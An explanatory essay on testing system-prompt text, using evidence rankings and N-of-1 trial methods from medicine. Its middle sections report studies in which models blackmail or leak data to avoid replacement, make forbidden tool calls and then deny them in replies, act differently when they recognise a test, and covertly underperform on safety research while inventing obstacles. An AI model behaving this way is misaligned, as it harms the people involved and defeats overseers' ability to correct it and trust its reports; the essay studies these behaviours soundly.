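### Constitutions and the advice a model gives

Many developers write values as well as technical rules into their prompts. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) sorts ethical statements from coding agents' configuration files into 30 categories and suggests that researchers build benchmarks to test whether such statements change what agents do.

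In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested constitutions for medical advice. They put one of three texts in the system prompt: the American Medical Association's principles for physicians, the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, or a simple safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". Ten open models answered 400 clinical dilemmas with each text and with no text. The other nine models scored every reply from 0 to 2 on respect for the patient's choices, avoidance of harm, benefit to the patient and justice.

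| Constitution | Average of ten models | MiMo-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| American Medical Association | 1.72 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| World Health Organization | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.25 |
| "First, do no harm" | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.45 |

The WHO text gave the best result for eight of the ten models and by far the worst for Llama-3-8B. That model's score fell on all four principles, including benefit to the patient, which suggests that its replies got worse in general. A deployer who picked the text with the best average would have made this model's advice worse. Checking is quick because 30 of the 400 dilemmas were enough to identify the same best text as the full set about 90% of the time.

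The improved scores may not reflect better judgement. The WHO text stresses patients' autonomy and fair access to care, and the scoring criteria award points for mentioning both. Justice had the largest average gain, from 1.36 to 1.53, and a model could earn some of that by adding a sentence about poorer patients to every reply. The panel of models agreed with human scorers nearly as well as the humans agreed with one another, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because people may also reward the added sentence. Testing a placebo constitution that mentioned the same subjects without recommending anything would help to separate the effect of mentioning them from better judgement.

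### When words and actions differ

A model that gives good advice may still act badly when it has tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools for looking up sensitive records, then asked for data that the models were not supposed to access. The neutral system prompt had no added ending, the safety version ended by telling the model to verify that each request was authorised, and the third ended by urging it to use its tools as much as possible. Software recorded every forbidden tool call separately from what the model wrote.

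The ending clearly changed what the models did. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied between endings by 21 to 57 points, depending on the model. These figures include the ending that pushed models to use their tools, so they may overstate how much the safety ending helps compared with no ending. A model that stops using its tools altogether also counts as perfectly safe on this measure, so a deployer should check that legitimate requests still get done.

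In 219 cases with the safety ending, a model still made the forbidden call and then refused the request in its final reply. The help-desk assistant could likewise issue a refund through its payment tool and then tell the customer that the policy rules one out. A scorer who read only the reply would count such a case as a success for the prompt.

### Forbidding a harmful act

The best-known test of a direct prohibition is in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4 handled email at a simulated company, and its system prompt gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning that goal and would replace the model the same day. In one version, they also showed that the executive responsible was having an affair, so the model could blackmail him. In another, a rival company asked for confidential blueprints.

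Anthropic ran each version 100 times with and without three extra lines in the system prompt, which told the model not to jeopardise human safety, not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information to outsiders. Blackmail fell from 96% of runs to 37%, and leaking fell from 96% to 75%. Both drops are much too large to be chance, but the model still often did what the prompt forbade.

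These percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents behave this way, and Anthropic knew of no real case. Its researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make Claude misbehave and closed off the harmless ways to pursue its goal. The same system prompt that contained the prohibition also gave Claude a strong goal that worked against it. In an ordinary deployment, with no such goal and other options available, the three lines might prevent a larger share of the harm, or there might be no harm to prevent.

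Anthropic also compared eight goals in a version of the leaking scenario without the threat of replacement. Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy, 57% when it was American interests, 26% when it was safe and responsible AI, and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. The company policy that conflicted with the goal also changed each time, so the 2% figure is not clear evidence for constitutions.

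A later study, *From 8B to Frontier*, reran these scenarios on 22 models, with 100 runs per condition. Its safety condition included an instruction not to jeopardise human safety. The table shows blackmail rates for some of the models.

| Model | Without the safety instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
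| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The same instruction nearly eliminated blackmail in one DeepSeek model and had no effect on it in another. Its effect also varied by behavior within a single model. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, it cut leaking from 54% to 12% and the rate at which the model let an executive die from 91% to 10–13%, but most of the blackmail continued. Someone who tested the instruction only on blackmail would have underrated it.

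No prompt can show a benefit on the last two models, because they never blackmailed anyone. The author credits their makers with largely fixing the problem, but the models may also have recognised the scenario, which had been public since 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also scored zero, identified the situation as a test in its replies. In Anthropic's original study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. A zero on a well-known test is therefore weak evidence that a deployer can omit a prohibition in other situations.

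Training may also explain much of the improvement. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced this kind of misconduct to zero. A deployer who pastes similar conversations or a published constitution into a system prompt is using a different treatment, which needs its own test.

#### When the request arrives

Most safety tests present the harmful request at the very start of a session. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) had agents complete up to 20 ordinary tasks first. Without a safety instruction, Llama-3.3-70B acted safely across 400 harmful requests 23.6% of the time when the request came first and 61.9% of the time after 20 tasks. Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt raised the rate at the start of a session to 60.6%, about the same as after 20 tasks without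 one, but most of the difference between early and late requests remained with the instruction in place.

McMillan found the opposite with coding agents, which tended to drop a commenting rule as a session went on. A prompt's effect may fade or grow during a session, so deployers should test the same requests early and late, with and without the text. If they test the old prompt in fresh sessions and the new one in long sessions, the new prompt could look safer even if it did nothing.

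### Framing that reduces effort

The most worrying side effect of a values text would be one that nobody sees in the replies. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes such an effect from the way work was framed. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing.

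That is a loss of more than a third. The model did not disclose it, and OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The company did not find the exact cause, but the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

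OpenAI varied the description of the job, not a constitution, so the result doesn't show that ethical text in a system prompt makes a model work less hard. But a constitution can give a model reasons to doubt a task, and a description of the company's mission changes how the work is framed. A deployer who adds either should run a set of ordinary tasks with and without the text and score the finished work, preferably with software. The deployer should rerun the tasks whenever the model changes, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, showed essentially no gap.

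## How far a result carries, and how kinds of evidence rank

Suppose a deployer finds a forum post, a benchmark of six models and another firm's careful test, all about the same system prompt line. Their conclusions conflict, and the deployer has to decide which to trust. Doctors often face the same problem, and many use a published ranking of kinds of evidence.

### The Oxford levels

Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine 2011 Levels of Evidence*, rank evidence separately for seven questions, such as how common a problem is and how accurate a test is. For the question "Does this intervention help?", the order is:

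| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A systematic review of randomised trials (a study that collects and assesses all of them), or a randomised N-of-1 trial |
| 2 | One randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect |
| 3 | A study that follows treated and untreated groups without randomising them |
| 4 | A series of treated patients, a comparison with past patients, or a study that starts from the outcome and looks back |
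| 5 | Reasoning from how the treatment ought to work |

According to the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *OCEBM Levels of Evidence*, a single N-of-1 trial can be level 1 evidence, the top level. Readers could take the original wording of level 1, "Systematic review of randomized trials or n-of-1 trials", to mean that only a review of many N-of-1 trials qualifies. *OCEBM Levels of Evidence* corrects this to "either N-of-1 randomized trials or systematic reviews of randomized trials".

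An experiment on one person (an N-of-1 trial) can rank alongside a review of trials with thousands because even the most rigorous group trial can't predict whether a treatment will work for a particular individual, as Vohra, Shamseer and colleagues (2015) explain in *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015 Statement*. If 60% of patients improve on a drug and 40% on a placebo, the drug helps on average, but a doctor still doesn't know whether the next patient will benefit. An N-of-1 trial tests that directly. For common harms, Howick and colleagues specify that the N-of-1 trial must be "with the patient you are raising the question about". They don't repeat this condition for benefits, but the same logic applies, because a trial on somebody else is much weaker evidence about this patient.

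Many claims about prompts would rank low on this scale. Comparing this month's replies with last month's is like comparing current patients with past ones, which is level 4 evidence. The forum writer's argument that a personal prompt was bound to help is based on how prompts ought to work, which is level 5 evidence.

The levels are only a starting point. Howick and colleagues let a reader lower the rating if a study is poor, imprecise or indirect, if studies disagree, or if the absolute effect is very small. A large effect can raise the rating, as with the bead in the child's nose. Evidence is indirect when its patients, treatment, comparison or outcome differ from those in question. This is probably the most common problem with published tests of prompts. The Wharton researchers' experiment on "please" was careful, but it used GPT-4o and physics questions, so it is only indirect evidence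 about a newer model that handles refunds.

### Objections to ranking evidence

In the philosophy thesis *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Blunt (2015) argues that medicine should stop using hierarchies of evidence. Blunt rejects two assumptions behind them. One is that good evidence about a treatment's average effect can justify a strong recommendation. The other is that a reader can judge each study without considering how it fits with the rest of the evidence.

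The objection to averages also applies to prompts, because the medical constitution with the best average score was the worst one for Llama-3-8B. Blunt makes the same objection even to GRADE, which about 90 organisations use to rate evidence, because it leaves out how much a treatment's effect varies and why.

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine defends its levels as a search aid for people with little time. It compares them to five boxes, each holding one kind of evidence, and asks which a busy doctor should open first. In January 2010, a search for articles on the drug warfarin and atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, returned 2,175 results. Only seven were tagged as randomised trials, few enough to read in an evening. The centre also says that lower-level evidence will sometimes be stronger, and that doctors can't decide what to do from the levels alone. They still have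 to consider whether the patient resembles those in the studies and whether another treatment would be better.

Blunt accepts that the earlier philosophical criticism doesn't rule out this modest use, but objects that too little evidence shows it improves patients' care. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine cites research on bias to justify its order, but that research concerns how trustworthy different studies are and doesn't show that doctors who follow the order choose better treatments. The centre says only that simple rankings might lead to better decisions on average. So a ranking is a reasonable way to decide what to read first, but it doesn't replace critical reading.

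### A ranking for claims about prompts

The ranking below is an original proposal that adapts the Oxford levels to prompts, and it is not based on experiments. Like those levels, it is meant as a guide to which evidence to look for first. It has two columns because "Does it work in my deployment?" and "Does it work in general?" need different evidence.

| Rank | Does it work in my deployment? | Does it work in general? |
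|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomised interleaved test on the deployer's own cases | Pooled series of single cases from many deployments |
| 2 | ABAB test in the deployment | Benchmark of several models |
| 3 | Pooled series of single cases from similar deployments | Randomised interleaved test in one deployment |
| 4 | Benchmark of several models | ABAB test in one deployment |
| 5 | AB comparison in the deployment | AB comparison in one deployment |
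| 6 | Another deployer's anecdote | Anecdote |

The help-desk team's interleaved test is the best evidence about its own assistant. It ranks third as evidence about whether the line helps in general, because all 140 cases come from one shop, one policy and one model. A pooled series ranks higher on the general question than on the team's own assistant. It can show that the line helped at 15 of 20 shops, but the team's shop may be more like the other five.

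If a prompt's effect appears only in live use, a live test that randomises users or periods takes first place, followed by ABAB.

The team's own AB comparison is direct, but it ranks below other people's experiments because it is unreliable. The ranking is close, and a sharp drop after several weeks of steady baseline may be stronger evidence than a benchmark of exam questions.

The order of the top two entries in the right-hand column depends on what "in general" means. A benchmark usually covers several models but fewer kinds of work than a series of deployments does. For a claim about models, such as Sergey Brin's remark about threats, the benchmark should come first. A single sound test in one deployment can refute a claim that a prompt always helps.

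Evidence about prompts should also move down in rank if the model has changed since the test, if the scorers knew which prompt produced each reply, or if someone chose the best of many wordings and measured it on the same cases used to choose it. It should move up if the effect is dramatic, as with the instruction to answer in French.

### From one case to many

A single-case experiment "has no generality" until researchers repeat it with other individuals, according to *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research*. The paper adds that group experiments often need repeating too. Tate, Perdices and colleagues (2016) distinguish two ways to repeat a single-case experiment in *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016*. Direct replication repeats the experiment with more people. Systematic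 replication changes something, such as the setting or the person who gives the treatment, to find out where the effect stops.

In a direct replication, the team would test the refund line at other shops with similar policies and the same model. In a systematic replication, they might try it on another model, in another language or at a bank. They would learn something about the line's limits if it failed at the bank, but ten more successes at clothing shops would give them little evidence about banks.

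Tate and colleagues repeat a rule that other specialists proposed for calling a treatment evidence-based. It requires at least five sound studies, by at least three teams in three places, with at least 20 cases in total. Twenty is a reasonable number, but even if a prompt line helped in all 20 of a random sample of deployments, it could still fail to help in up to 14% of similar deployments, at the usual 95% confidence level. After three successes out of three, that upper limit is 63%.

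#### Pooling the results

Researchers can combine a series of N-of-1 trials into one estimate by giving more weight to the more precise results. Carrozzo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Two‐Arm Crossover Randomized Controlled Trial Versus Meta‐Analysis of N‐of‐1 Studies*, use this formula:

weight = 1 ÷ (squared standard error + τ²)

Here τ² allows for differences between individuals. For prompts, it can stand for how much the true effect varies between deployments. Suppose three shops test the refund line.

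| Shop | Fall in forbidden promises | Standard error | Weight if the true effect is the same everywhere | Weight if it varies with a standard deviation of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 points | 3.5 | 22% | 33% |
| Second | 2 points | 2.0 | 67% | 40% |
| Third | 15 points | 5.0 | 11% | 26% |

If the effect is the same in every shop, the pooled estimate is a fall of 5 points, which depends mostly on the second shop because it ran the largest test. If the effect varies between shops, each shop adds some new information however small its test, and the estimate is a fall of 8 points. But that is an average, and because of the variation between shops, a fourth shop's result could plausibly be anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 6. Three shops are also too few to estimate that variation well, so the real uncertainty is larger.

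Pooling N-of-1 trials can require far fewer people than an ordinary trial. In simulations by Carrozzo and colleagues, a series of N-of-1 trials needed about 60 people for at least an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. A trial that gave each person both treatments once needed about 300, and one that gave each person a single treatment needed 600 to 840. The difference in total observation was smaller, because each person in the N-of-1 series went through six periods. The three designs used about 360, 600, and 600 to 840 periods of observation, respectively.

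In these simulations, the treatment also had the same effect on everyone, and people differed only in their starting points. It is unsafe to assume the same of prompts, because one safety instruction affected blackmail very differently in different models. When effects vary that much, running more cases at the same three shops is not a substitute for testing at a fourth.

#### Reporting every case

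A pooled estimate is only as reliable as the selection of cases behind it. If a prompt line is useless but only the deployers who saw good replies publish, pooling their results gives a precise but wrong estimate. Behaviour analysts address this with a consecutive controlled case series, in which a clinic runs a single-case experiment with every patient who meets fixed criteria, in order of arrival, and reports all of them, including those the treatment didn't help.

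ICN's *The Consecutive Controlled Case Series* (2020), a summary of a paper by Hagopian, describes three versions of this design. A clinic can go back through its records, plan the series in advance for better control, or randomise the patients, making it a full trial. A good series also includes treatments that therapists tried and abandoned. *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment*, on children with autism who run away from carers, records two treatments in which therapists tried not reacting to the behaviour, then switched to another method.

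*Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* (Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a study that accounts for every patient. The researchers screened all 158 patients admitted over four years for severe problem behaviour, gave a reason for each of the 60 they excluded, and examined 749 changes of therapist, place or task during treatment. Problem behaviour returned after 25% of these changes, and at least once in 70 of the 98 remaining patients. New tasks caused about as much problem behaviour as new people and places.

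The 25% is hard to interpret because chance alone could produce a figure that high. Problem behaviour counted as having returned if any of the next three sessions was worse than all of the previous five. If sessions varied only at random, the worst of the eight would be among the last three 37.5% of the time, or less often if many sessions had no problem behaviour. The study is therefore more useful as an example of how to count cases than as a measure of how often a treatment fails in a new setting.

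An agency that runs help desks for 25 shops could do the same with the refund line. It would write down which shops qualify, run the same interleaved test at each, and publish all 25 results. Even if the line failed at eight shops, those results would be useful, because the eight might have something in common, such as a policy too long for the assistant to quote.

### How long a result lasts

Deployers replace their models much faster than patients change, and each new model is a new case. Rudyk and Oertel (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models using 19,620 answers generated for 218 Python functions. Structured prompts helped the newer GPT models less than the older ones, and sometimes made the newer models perform worse. Qwen models still gained substantially from techniques such as including worked examples.

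The direction of change isn't predictable either. *Prompt Migration* (2025) is the Tursio developers' account of moving their application from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. The newer model needed more explicit instructions, and their prompts grew from a few lines to a page. A year later, Anthropic was shortening Claude Code's system prompt.

Moving a prompt between models is worth trying because it often works, though not reliably. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took chess-puzzle prompts that software had optimised for one model and tested them on others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

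A prompt found by trying many candidates may carry over less well to other models and tasks if it contains no real advice. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for irrelevant text that happened to raise one model's score on one benchmark. The gains mostly disappeared on other models and benchmarks, except when the text was moved between two sets of mathematics problems. A deployer who has picked the best of 50 wordings will probably also lose some of the gain on a different model or task.

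Even rewording a prompt can change its effects. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured the effects of personas under one wording and used them to predict the effects under another. Measuring again under the new wording gave better predictions in all six pairs of models. The two sets of effects had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but much of that came from an average shift that all personas shared. Without that shift, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.63. Two versions of a prompt can therefore have similar effects overall and still differ in which persona helps most.

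Updates also affect models that score replies. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) kept the scoring prompts fixed and changed the version of the model that judged search results. New versions misjudged some items that earlier versions had judged correctly. In nearly all of the six model families, this happened more with a complex scoring guide than with a simple prompt. If the help-desk team updates its judge between two tests, the measured failure rate may change even though the assistant is the same.

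A team should report a prompt's test result with the model's version and the date. The saved cases and the written definition of a failure stay useful much longer than the result. When a new model arrives, the team can rerun its saved cases under both prompts, rescore a sample by hand, and know within a day whether the tested line still helps.

### Whether testing pays

Trials have not convincingly shown that patients do better when their doctors test treatments on them individually, in N-of-1 trials, though it seems obvious that they should. Samuel, Wootton and colleagues (2022), in *A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials*, found 12 studies that assigned some patients to N-of-1 trials and others to usual care. Eight had published results, and only one of those showed a significant benefit on its main measure, how acceptable parents found a drug for attention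 deficit hyperactivity disorder. That study had not really randomised the families, because it compared clinics that used N-of-1 trials with clinics that didn't.

Most of the studies were too small to detect a modest benefit, and few if any recruited as many patients as planned. Five did find an advantage on a secondary measure, such as less medication or fewer episodes of atrial fibrillation. The evidence is therefore consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

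A newer trial suggests that a careful test can fail to help. Goodwin, Chandereng and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care*, recruited 212 stressed adults. Half followed a 12-week schedule that alternated meditation, yoga and brisk walking, then received a report on which had reduced their stress most. The other half used the same three methods however they liked. Everyone then picked one method for the last two weeks. On a scale from 0 to 10, stress fell by 0.50 in the first group and 0.31 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.496).

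Only 41 of the 81 people (51%) who received a recommendation and made a choice followed it. About 35% would have chosen the recommended method by chance, given how popular each method was, so the reports seem to have changed few decisions. Those who followed the advice did improve more than the comparison group (p = 0.049), but Goodwin and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and people who take advice may differ in other ways. Some recommendations may also have been due to luck, since one of the three methods will come out ahead even if all three work equally well.

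Prompt testing is much cheaper, but a test is still worth running only if its result could change what the deployer does. Suppose each forbidden promise costs the help-desk shop $40. The shop gets 1,040 hard cases a year, so a line that cuts the failure rate by 10 points saves $4,160 a year, and one that raises it by 10 points costs the same. Before testing, the team sees a 60% chance that the line helps by this much, a 25% chance that it does nothing and a 15% chance that it does harm.

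Without a test, the team would add the line, since it is more likely to help than to harm. A perfect test would change that decision only if the line does harm, so it is worth 15% of $4,160, or $624 a year. If writing definitions, preparing cases and scoring replies takes two days of staff time at $400 a day, the test costs $800, which is more than it saves. The larger shop, with 40 hard cases a day, could gain or lose $58,400 a year, so the same test is worth $8,760 a year there.

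Several things could change this calculation. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so they are worth somewhat less than perfect ones. If the shop expects to change models in six months, the first result is worth half as much, but the next test will be cheaper because the cases already exist. If a wrong answer could injure someone, as when an assistant discusses medicines, even a small chance of that can justify a long test. For a personal prompt that only changes the tone of replies, trying it for a week is probably enough.

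### What to report

Other deployers can use a test only if they know what the tester did. Published reports of single-case research often omit this. Vohra and colleagues cite a review of 100 reports of N-of-1 trials, of which 79% did not identify the main outcome and 64% did not mention whether there were any harms. Tate and colleagues describe a sample of 20 reports on single patients, of which nine gave no information about the design and four described it incorrectly.

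Both groups wrote checklists to fix this. CENT 2015, by Vohra and colleagues, adapts the standard checklist for randomised trials to N-of-1 trials. SCRIBE 2016 has 26 items and covers single-case experiments more broadly. The table below adapts the main items from both to a prompt, using the help-desk team's test as the example.

| Item | What the help-desk team would report |
|---|---|
| Text | The exact line, its position and the rest of the system prompt |
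| Case | Model version, settings, tools, dates and kind of customer |
| Selection | 200 hard cases, of which 60 served for drafting and 140 for the test |
| Design | Each of the 140 cases run once under both prompts, in random order |
| Main measure | Forbidden promises, with the written definition and the scorers' agreement |
| Blinding | Whether the scorers knew which prompt produced each reply |
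| Adherence | How often the assistant quoted the policy under each prompt |
| Changes | Failed calls, dropped cases and departures from the plan |
| Result | 42 failures without the line and 28 with it, a fall of 10 points (interval from 3 to 17) |
| Harms | Refusals of refunds that customers were owed, and any other side effects |
| Other attempts | Every other wording and measure that the team tried |
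| Interests | Who wrote the line and whether anyone earns money from it |

The rest of the system prompt belongs in the report because a line's effect can depend on the text around it, as it did with Anthropic's length limits. CENT lists a patient's other treatments among the items to report for the same reason. The row on other attempts matters most for prompts that people share online, because a reader can't otherwise tell a planned test from the best of 20 attempts.

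Checklists seem to make reports slightly more complete. Tate and colleagues cite a review of more than 16,000 randomised trials, which found that journals endorsing the standard checklist published fuller reports on 25 of 27 items, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. Those journals may also have already had more careful authors. A complete report lets readers notice when the test it describes is bad.

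Tate and colleagues also ask for the raw data. The shop can't publish its customers' conversations, but it can publish a list of 140 case numbers with a pass or fail under each prompt. Another deployer could then recalculate the result to check the team's count, and pool the data with results from other shops.
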